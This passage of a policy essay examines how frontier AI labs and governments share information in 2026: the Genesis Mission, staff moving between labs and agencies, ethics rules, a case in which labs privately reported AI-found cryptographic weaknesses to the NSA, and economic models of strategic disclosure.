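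The Genesis Mission is a much bigger program of the same kind. The White House announced it in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

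AI companies are involved in the Genesis Mission at nearly every level. In October 2026, eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. Large teams applying to one $293 million funding round had to include a company. The first 278 team awards involved more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits.

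The laboratory partnerships are mostly arrangements for using products. Anthropic describes its part as giving researchers access to Claude and to a team of engineers, who would build tools for energy, biology and scientific productivity. Lawrence Livermore uses Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise, which any large company can buy. Neither announcement promises the Department of Energy access to models before release. OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the department, from December 2025, is slightly more open-ended. It sets up a framework for "information sharing and coordination", under which the two sides could discuss a future model. But the examples OpenAI gives are about scientific work, such as fusion.

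More information may pass through day-to-day contact than through the agreements. A company engineer who spends months working beside a team of chemists might suggest they wait for the next model because it will handle their problem much better. The chemists would then know something about an unreleased capability that CAISI might not. But they would probably see it as good news for their project and have no reason to tell anyone who deals with chemical weapons.

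The Genesis Mission may move closer to security work. Section 4(d) of the White House memorandum directs the energy secretary to use the mission to develop national security uses of AI, including with private companies. Teams doing that work would have more reason to ask for models before release, and more of their members would have clearances. But the section covers only the use of AI, so teams that want to know what else a new model can do will have to ask the lab.

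## People who move between labs and government

Governments and labs can also learn about each other by hiring people who have worked for the other. These people bring technical judgement, knowledge of how their former employer makes decisions, and personal access, all of which lose value at different rates.

Technical judgement is largely the ability to tell important test results from unimportant ones. Someone who has tested models inside a lab knows, for example, that a low score may only mean the testers gave up too early. That lesson will probably hold for years, but their knowledge of a particular model goes out of date in months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra within about two months of each other, so a researcher who left in the spring of 2026 may never have used Astra.

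People who move between labs and government can bring knowledge of how the other side makes decisions, such as who in a lab can postpone a launch or whose objection can stop a letter from the Commerce Department. That knowledge probably stays useful for a few years, until a reorganization. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official complains that Anthropic's inability to communicate effectively hurt it in both the Pentagon dispute and the quarrel over Fable 5. That is one side's view, but a former official on Anthropic's staff might have foreseen how the administration would react to a blog post dismissing Amazon's report.

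Personal access is the least dependable of the three. At the start of 2026, David Sacks was the person to know on AI. He stepped down as AI czar in March, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, and joined the president's council of science advisers. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by June his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave too, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on their work. In October Trump gave the coordinating job to Jay Clayton (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). A lab that hired someone in January for a friendship with Krishnan would have needed another contact by July. But Sacks could still reach Trump in May, when he reportedly helped to stop the executive order, so access seems to depend more on the relationship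 than on the post.

### Moves in both directions

| Person | Earlier post | Later post | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI, governance | UK AI Security Institute, later its chief technology officer | 2023 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind, research | UK AI Security Institute, research director | 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center; earlier OpenAI | US AI Safety Institute, head of AI safety | April 2024 |
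| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA until February 2024 | OpenAI, board member | June 2024 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | Anthropic, uses of AI for public benefit | 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Biden White House, technology and national security | Anthropic, head of national security policy | 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister until July 2024 | Anthropic and Microsoft, senior adviser | October 2025 |
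| Collin Burns | Anthropic, research; earlier OpenAI | CAISI, director | April 2026, for four days |

People who moved from government to labs knew how officials think, while those who went into government mostly brought technical judgement. Christiano, for example, had led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want, and the institute hired him to design and run tests of frontier models.

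Nakasone's knowledge of the NSA became more useful after he joined OpenAI, because the June 2026 order put the agency in charge of designating covered frontier models. The NSA has changed directors since he left, so he may have no special tie to the present one, but he knows how such an agency weighs threats.

Some companies hire people for their access to officials. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta chose Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, to lead its AI policy work partly because she gets along with Trump's technology advisers, and that Anthropic had made no similar hire. Anthropic did add Chris Liddell, a White House official from Trump's first term, to its board in February 2026 (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*). But a board seat does not involve daily contact with the White House, and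 the company still faced the export controls in June.

Anthropic had also hired several former Biden staffers in one year, which annoyed Trump officials working on AI, according to The Information. The company then considered a Republican for a government-relations job, but called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration.

### CAISI's directors in 2026

Collin Burns was in some ways well suited to run the government's testing center, since he had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He started on Monday 20 April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's reporting. The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic and that some senior White House figures had not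 heard about his selection beforehand. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still in the onboarding process. Both accounts may be right, since new employees often spend their first week on paperwork.

The White House had some reason to worry, because Anthropic was suing the government and Burns would have been in charge of testing his former colleagues' work. But Susan Wiles had met Anthropic's chief executive in the West Wing three days before Burns started, so the White House was willing to deal with the company itself. It could also have kept Burns and had a deputy test Anthropic's models.

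Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Lab researchers considering a government post will presumably remember what happened to Burns.

The Commerce Department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, according to MeriTalk. Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, though the department had called him simply the next director in its April statement.

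Arvind Raman then became acting director, three weeks after he was sworn in as head of NIST, CAISI's parent body. He was still leading both organizations in September (ANSI, 2026). Raman is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University whose research covers atomic force microscopy and human biomechanics. Neither he nor Fall came from a frontier lab. CAISI's staff could run the tests for them, but a director also has to tell a cabinet secretary which result is alarming and persuade a lab to hand over a better version of its model, and Burns's background would have helped with both.

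CAISI also seems to have lost standing. PYMNTS noted that the White House did not name CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law making CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. It could protect the center from closure, but the administration could presumably still replace its director.

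### Holding both jobs at once

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI, according to the U.S. Army Reserve (2025). Weil had shown OpenAI's deep research tool to officials in January.

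*Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the four executives would take a two-week training course, earn an estimated $10,000 a year, and not withdraw from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony. An Army spokesman said the four were not making purchasing decisions. Nearly all of the roughly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides interviewed strongly supported the idea of bringing technical talent into uniform but had concerns about how the Army had introduced the unit.

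A year later, when the Army commissioned three more executives in June 2026, it described much stricter rules. A spokesman said the executives must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They must also file confidential financial disclosures, and lawyers review each task the new officers get, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). The change may be smaller than it looks, because criminal law already barred officers from official work that affected their own finances.

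These rules also limit what the Army can learn. Its chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Sankar "cannot deal with any program AI" as a reservist but has been very helpful on managing talent. The unit's other known work includes munitions supply chains, placing software developers in combat units, and adapting self-driving technology to boats and aircraft. This work may be useful, but a general wouldn't learn from it what an unreleased model can do. Weil had left OpenAI by June 2026, The Next Web noted. He remained an Army officer, but the Army lost its link to the lab through him. The Navy plans a similar program, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026).

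Sacks had a far more powerful double role, serving as AI czar while remaining a partner at his venture capital firm. He was a "special government employee", a status that lets a person work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep a private job. The White House also gave him waivers from the conflict-of-interest law. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. He could tell the president things about the industry that few career officials knew, but Trump had no easy way to tell when his advice reflected his interests as an investor.

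In section 5(b) of his June 2026 memorandum on national security, Trump ordered the Office of Personnel Management to "initiate efforts to establish" something broader, an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people outside government who would help federal agencies as needed. The White House set a 3 October deadline for starting this work, the same as for the security partnerships, but no deadline for establishing the reserve. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the reserve to draw on the private sector.

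The memorandum doesn't specify how many people the reserve needs, who pays them, whether they get security clearances, or what happens when an agency wants advice about a member's own employer. The last question is the hardest because, in a crisis over an OpenAI model, the most useful reservists would probably be OpenAI engineers, who would also have the most to lose from honest advice. Engineers from a rival lab might exaggerate the danger. Recently departed employees with no remaining shares would be a better choice, but they may be hard to find.

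### What the rules allow

US law restricts officials during and after their service. While in office, they commit a crime if they take a substantial part in a matter that affects their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver. Those interests include the interests of a spouse or minor child and of any organization with which the official is negotiating about a future job, according to a nominee's ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics. A CAISI tester who starts job talks with Google therefore has to stop working on tests that could affect Google's profits.

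A separate impartiality rule covers people arriving from a lab. For a year after leaving a company, a federal employee normally needs permission to work on a specific matter in which that company is a party. Burns would probably have needed permission to oversee a test of Mythos. The rule is sensible, but it can keep experts away from the models they know best.

Post-employment law mostly restricts former officials' contact with the government. Suppose a senior CAISI official negotiates a testing agreement with OpenAI and then takes a job there. She may never lobby the government about that agreement, and for a year she may not lobby her old agency about anything. But she can start work at once and tell her new colleagues how CAISI chooses its tests and whose opinion counts. The law therefore limits her use of her personal access, which would fade anyway, but not her use of what she knows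 about how officials decide. The law also lets her give the government purely scientific or technical information if she follows procedures that the agency accepts, so a lab could have her explain test results to officials.

Retired generals of Nakasone's rank face a longer, two-year ban on lobbying the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. His ban ended in 2026.

In Britain, former ministers may not lobby the government for two years after leaving office, and they must seek advice before taking a new job. These rules are not law, and the main deterrent to breaking them is embarrassment. An advisory committee, ACOBA, gave the advice until the government abolished it in October 2025 and split its work between two other bodies. Shortly before that, ACOBA cleared Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft on condition that he did not lobby for them or use privileged information. As prime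 minister, he had obtained the labs' promise of early access to their models and founded the institute that tests them. His two-year lobbying ban ended in July 2026.

Confidentiality agreements can keep a former lab employee from telling a new government employer about a danger. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Suppose a researcher joins CAISI knowing that her old lab is training a model that is surprisingly good at designing viruses. The training is legal, so the law probably doesn't protect her if she tells CAISI about it. She can still propose a virology test that any competent expert might think of. California's SB 53 goes further and protects employees who assess serious risks at large labs if they report a catastrophic danger to federal authorities, but it is much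 less help to someone who has already left.

Labs have also tried to restrict criticism. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

Lobbying offers good data on whether companies value expertise or connections more. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) covers about 37,000 people who lobbied the US federal government between 1999 and 2008. It counts a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaign, taking the donation as a sign of an existing relationship. The median donation was only $500. It counts a lobbyist as a specialist if at least a quarter of their work, by value, was on the same issue in every year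 they were active.

They then compared the prices on about 191,000 reports outside lobbying firms had filed, adjusting for the issue, the year and the number of lobbyists. Clients paid 3 to 5 percent more when the team included a relevant specialist, and 8 to 10 percent more when it included someone connected to a politician who handled the issue. On an average report of $63,200, the connection was worth about $5,000 to $6,300. When they estimated the value of individual lobbyists, specialists earned no premium, while people with White House experience earned 12 to 15 percent more.

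Connections also shaped what lobbyists worked on. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defense committee, for example, lobbyists connected to that politician became more likely to work on defense issues. Lobbyists earned the most from their connections when their party was in power. In the first year of George W. Bush's second term, Republican lobbyists earned up to 30 percent more than Democratic ones.

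But politicians did seem to want expertise. About 17 percent of the non-specialists connected to a typical politician came from the opposing party, compared with about 26 percent of the specialists. Bertrand and colleagues argue that a simple exchange of favors wouldn't explain this difference. A politician who wants to be well informed has a reason to hear experts with the opposite bias.

These results apply best to hires like Powell McCormick's, where a company pays for someone who knows the people in power, and much less well to a researcher who joins CAISI. The study measured what clients would pay for help influencing decisions, whereas an agency needs to find out whether a model is dangerous. It also counted lobbyists as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues, so a lawyer who handled little except telecommunications qualified without having the technical skill to build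 a phone network.

Technical judgement is also probably worth more in AI than in the average lobbying case, especially to a government, because it is scarcer. The study found that many non-specialists entered an issue when it became popular, which suggests that a newcomer could learn enough or bring in an expert from industry or a university. But few people have tested an unreleased frontier model, and most of them work for the labs.

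### Understanding and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. In its crudest form, an official who moves to a lab has made a bargain to go easy on it in return for a well-paid job. But an official could also try to win such a job by running excellent, demanding tests, since labs need good testers. There is no public evidence of a bargain behind any of the moves in the table.

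A subtler version is that officials and labs recruit from the same circle and share its assumptions. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes this kind of charge about Jason Matheny, who held senior posts in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022. It reports that he and staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and that the staff ultimately pushed for policies Anthropic supported. When Matheny left, though, Anthropic was a year old and had not yet released a model to the public. Shared beliefs about the dangers of AI explain the agreement at least as well as money does, although people who all hold the same beliefs are less likely to notice when one of them is wrong.

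The best argument for hiring from labs is that governments have few other ways to get people who can challenge a lab's claims. Senator Budd's letter defending CAISI praised its experts as a trusted resource for leading AI companies and pointed to their published research on security flaws in Chinese models. That research is only mild evidence against capture, since American labs welcome criticism of their Chinese rivals.

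Britain's institute is a better test case. It hired Leung from OpenAI and Irving from Google DeepMind, and it depends on the labs for early access, but it still published the embarrassing results of its July 2026 tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Capture is a bigger worry with people who leave government for a lab, because the hope of a job can affect their work while they are still in government, before any post-employment rule applies. An agency can reduce the risk by hiring from several labs and having a second tester repeat the tests behind important results. It can also publish its findings, which CAISI has stopped doing, so that outsiders can see whether it treats one company more gently than another.

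## How the 2026 cryptography findings reached governments

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some of the cryptography behind internet security is weaker than experts had thought. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets one computer prove its identity to another. Banks, websites and armies rely on it. The labs told the US government privately, and the public learned of the findings on 2 December. Enough people have since described the episode for readers to follow all five steps of a warning, from a lab noticing a danger to a government acting on it. Several dates and nearly all the technical content are still secret.

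### From the labs to the NSA and CAISI

Both labs found the weaknesses by deliberately searching for them. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they explained that they test the cryptographic skills of unreleased models to learn what the models can do and to give defenders time. The companies wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Owners of affected systems therefore have to change to a different kind of cryptography, whereas a software update can usually fix a programming mistake.

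The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, already exists. It is a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break today's codes. Ma (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that governments and businesses had been working on the switch for years. The new methods use different mathematics, and the labs' findings don't affect the US standards for them. The findings were therefore a reason to speed up a change that was already under way.

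No general federal rule required the labs to report these findings. VandeHei traces the episode to private conversations between the labs and the administration that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

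VandeHei describes progress toward an attack, while the companies describe weaknesses they had already found. Both accounts can be true, since a weakness may make a code far easier to break but still impractical for anyone to break. Or the labs may have reported general progress in the summer and the specific weaknesses later.

It is hard to say how early the warning came, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore can't check their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, offers the best clue. One of its sources said that Anthropic had paused such work in October at the NSA's request, and that the pause had delayed the company by nearly two months. The NSA must therefore have known something worrying by about mid-October, seven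 weeks before the public did. If the summer conversations already covered the weaknesses, officials had between ten weeks and five months of warning.

The labs also reached the NSA's codebreakers, who could understand the findings. But the NSA both protects classified US networks and spies on foreign ones, so it has reasons to want a weakness fixed and to want it kept secret. CAISI's parent body, NIST, sets cryptographic standards for civilian use, but it is not known whether CAISI's staff passed the findings on to NIST's cryptographers.

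### The request to pause

Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report of 3 December. According to people familiar with the matter, the NSA had responded some weeks earlier by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. At the time of the report, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

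On 6 December Reuters reported that Google had also paused, citing two anonymous sources who said that all three labs had done so and that Google's work had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether every lab had complied. The Reuters account is more specific and probably more reliable, but its two sources may not know what every team in three large companies is doing.

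The scope of the pause is also unclear. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Either its researchers had finished that work before October or the NSA had not asked them to stop it. The companies did not mention a pause in their statement of 5 December, though they said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

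Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break American encryption, according to VandeHei. No report describes a legal order behind the request, so a lab could presumably have refused. But all three labs had seen the Commerce Department force two Anthropic models off the market in June, and the NSA's view of a model could affect when they released their next one.

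### Two official texts on one day

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which hold classified information, to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the passage that caused the most alarm, in which the agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

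The same day, the NSA signed a much calmer joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and also put it on its website. They wrote that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

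The texts are consistent. "Significant" describes how much harm the weaknesses could do, while "immediate and widespread" describes how soon the harm could come and how many people it could affect. The NSA was writing for people whose information may have to stay secret for decades, and it warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read once they can. A weakness that nobody can exploit until 2032 could therefore expose an agent's name sent today, but it hardly matters to someone paying an electricity bill.

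In their joint wording, the agencies ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, which left open the possibility of an immediate threat to a few valuable targets. They may not have intended that reading, but a worried bank or embassy could easily have noticed it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for faster change that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when. Yet according to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, though they welcomed it. It seems the labs had a say in the timing and the government made the final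 decision.

### What Britain learned from Washington

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists on 3 December that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) identifies that partner as the NSA.

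Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and that it concerned algorithms now in use. He declined to name them or say whether the danger involved quantum computers. He said there was no immediate threat, a simpler statement than the American one, and he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he referred them to the NSA. Governments that share classified intelligence normally expect their partners to ask before passing it on, so he may not have been free to answer.

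Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the NSA that the breakthroughs might seriously endanger encryption, but said the danger was neither imminent nor widespread, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

The date of the NSA's briefing is not public, so the NCSC may have known for weeks or for a day. The labs deal directly with Britain's AI Security Institute, but no published account describes them reporting the weaknesses to it. If they didn't, Britain depended on the NSA for what it learned about the weaknesses and when.

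### A week of guessing

Much of the confusion came from a coincidence of timing. Anthropic's lattice papers appeared on Monday and described a theoretical attack on the mathematics of the new standards. On Wednesday the NSA urged everyone to adopt those standards because of unnamed discoveries by AI companies. Readers could reasonably wonder whether the government was recommending vulnerable standards.

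The papers were unrelated to the warning. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on Wednesday that the NCSC had already advised organizations to keep to their existing timetables despite the lattice research. But the NSA did not distinguish the papers from the warning that day. Whitehouse did on Thursday, and the two labs confirmed the distinction on Saturday.

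NIST could have helped clear things up, but according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, it posted only one short statement, late on Thursday, with no link from its home page or news pages. NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones. It named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures. Soghoian, an independent security expert, understands that the people who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and would risk losing access to more information if they spoke.

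Others offered hints and inferences. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, wrote that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". He advised readers to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older methods. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one common elliptic curve was "broken". Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, reached a similar conclusion from the NSA's technical guidance. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the guidance told operators to remove several unapproved methods, some of which protect ordinary websites.

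The word "broken" added to the confusion. Cryptographers may call a code broken if an attack is faster than its designers promised, even if the attack would still cost more than any government could spend. Most other people take the word to mean that someone can read their messages. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the switch a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

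Bitcoin, whose owners authorize payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, fell by more than a quarter, from about $59,600 at Tuesday's close to about $43,300 on Saturday. Some of the fall may have been a sensible response to the news, but investors couldn't tell how much without the name of an affected algorithm.

On Saturday, 5 December, the companies and the government coordinated their message more closely. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the NSA's warning referred to their findings and said there was no immediate threat to the public. On X, the White House promoted their statement and one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between these companies and the government "essential". Bitcoin rose to nearly $44,700 within three minutes of the companies' statement but lost the whole gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief.

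The companies had still not named an algorithm. A hospital or utility that had followed the news all week would have found several different timetables:

- The NSA wanted the most sensitive US networks to accelerate immediately.
- Anthropic and OpenAI planned to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, with the critical ones finished earlier.
- The NCSC kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030, for the highest-priority British systems.
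- NIST had promised new dates but not yet published them.

### What officials could check for themselves

A government can check a mathematical weakness more easily than most of what a lab tells it about a model. If the lab shares its reasoning, the NSA's mathematicians can go through it line by line without needing the model. Whitehouse's use of the word "valid" suggests that somebody did this, although it isn't clear whether his own staff checked the work or relied on the NSA.

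The labs' forecast that they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power is much harder to verify, because it depends on what their unreleased models can do and which ideas their researchers would try next. To test it, officials would need the models and a great deal of computing power, or at least the full records of the labs' experiments. The public accounts don't show whether officials had any of these.

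The reassurance also came partly from the labs, since the three agencies wrote that they had made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". The agencies had good reason to ask the people who knew the work best, and having two labs to question gave them some protection against a mistake or exaggeration by either one. But the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and if they hadn't, neither lab's finding confirmed the other's.

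Soghoian raises a different possibility, that the NSA already knew about the weakness. The agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and it closely guards its successes at breaking codes. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a common encryption program. The NSA denied the report. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is weak evidence against prior knowledge, because an agency exploiting such a weakness might not have told even a close ally. Only people with access to the secret files can settle the question. If the NSA already knew, the main thing it learned from the labs was that others could now find the weakness too.

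### The argument over secrecy

The private part of the warning worked well. Two competing companies reported a serious danger while few others knew of it, though no law required them to. They told an agency with the skill to judge the mathematics, and it had weeks, probably months, to prepare. By the time the NSA warned the public, it had written technical guidance, and eight large companies were ready to support it within the day.

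Everyone else depended on what a few officials and executives decided to release. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thinks the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics itself. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions, because the harm falls on the whole economy.

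The delay before 2 December may not have harmed most organizations much, since two more months make little difference to a change that takes years. It was worse for anyone sending information that must stay secret for a long time, because adversaries could keep collecting it. The vagueness of the warning probably did more damage than the delay. Soghoian fears that frightened organizations will rush the switch without proper testing and knock out important systems.

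There is good reason to keep the method secret, since attackers could use it at once and defenders need years to replace the affected systems. Even naming an algorithm would help a rival by showing where to look and that the search was likely to succeed. But outsiders already had strong hints from the NSA's own guidance, and Prince had told the public to assume the worst about both main families. A capable spy agency would therefore have learned fairly little from an official list of affected methods, while a town's water utility could have used it to decide what to replace first.

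Pausing the research is harder to defend. Sam Altman said on a podcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when", and called encryption a special case. An early pause limits how much there is to steal, but the labs still need better security to protect what they have already found. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have put that security in place.

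Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, made the opposing case that week in a Fortune article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their statement, although by most accounts they had paused some of the research she defends.

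Soghoian told Reuters much the same: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources pointed to estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If so, Anthropic's pause had already used up about two-thirds of that lead, though the estimates concern AI in general, and China may be further behind or even ahead in this field. Goldwasser's argument is strongest against a long pause. A few weeks to secure the labs' computers could be worth the lost time, but by December Anthropic's pause had lasted much longer. Defenders also need the research to find out how far the weaknesses extend.

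The NSA is considering stricter controls, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, labs would have to limit what their customers' models can do in the field, and the agency would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In a discouraging precedent, the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption in the 1990s and ultimately failed.

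Clearances would be especially awkward for the labs' foreign researchers. One source told Reuters that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it. A guaranteed first look would give the NSA more certainty than it had in the summer of 2026, when it heard about the weaknesses because the labs chose to call. But a researcher who expects to lose access to a discovery by reporting it has a reason to work on something else or to do the same work in another country.

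## What a lab has reason to tell, and whether officials can believe it

Labs have reasons both to keep quiet about what they find and to make their models sound as powerful as possible. Economists have studied since the early 1980s how much a listener can learn from someone who knows more and has their own interests. Their results help to judge what officials can believe.

### Motives for silence and for exaggeration

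If a lab reports a danger, officials may ask for a delay, choose the model's first customers or, as with Fable 5, force the model off the market. The more a lab has committed to spend, the harder it is to go months without selling its best product. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and the filing's footnotes show nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, most of them stretching into the 2030s, according to *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026). Scherer is a critic of Anthropic, but the figure comes from the company's own filing. *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better* (Bonifacic, 2026) concluded from the same filing that the company was "rightly worried about its regulatory future".

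A lab also has reasons to make big claims about its models. An agency choosing a supplier wants the most capable model, and investors pay for expected growth. Even a dangerous capability can be a selling point, because a model that can break into a bank's network can also help the bank find security flaws before an attacker does.

A lab can have both motives at once. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes the two companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. An official who can't tell which motive is stronger doesn't know whether to adjust a lab's claims up or down.

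### When silence gives a lab away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the classic argument about disclosure in 1981. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, they assumed that people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose a lab has measured a model's danger on a scale from 0 to 1 and can show officials the test records. The officials know the lab has a result, and the lab wants their estimate of the danger to be as low as possible.

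If every lab with a result above 0.5 kept quiet, officials would take silence to mean about 0.75. A lab with a result of 0.6 would then do better to disclose it. But once labs with results up to 0.75 disclose them, officials take silence to mean nearly 0.9, so a lab at 0.8 has a reason to disclose too. Economists call this process unraveling, and it continues until only a lab with the worst possible result has nothing to gain from disclosure. Officials don't need a law to get the information, as long as they treat silence with enough suspicion.

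In practice, unraveling often stops early. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites food labels, where makers of healthy products tend to disclose and other makers often don't. It adds that AI companies can be just as selective in their system cards, which it calls model cards.

With AI, unlike food, danger is also much easier to prove than safety. A lab can prove that a model can write a working cyberattack by having it write one, but a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't, since a better tester might succeed on the next try. Grossman and Milgrom's argument works only if labs can prove both danger and safety.

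### When silence can hide a result

In 1985 Ronald Dye considered a listener who isn't sure whether the other side has any evidence. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The lab has evidence of it with probability q, and otherwise knows no more than the official, perhaps because nobody ran the right test. The lab still wants the official's estimate to be low.

Call the official's estimate after silence t. The lab will show any result below t, because that lowers the estimate, and withhold any result above it. A silent lab is then in one of two situations:

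- It has no evidence. This happens with probability 1 − q, and the danger is then 1/2 on average.
- It has evidence of a danger above t. This happens with probability q(1 − t), and the danger is then (1 + t)/2 on average.

The official's estimate has to equal the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + q(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)]

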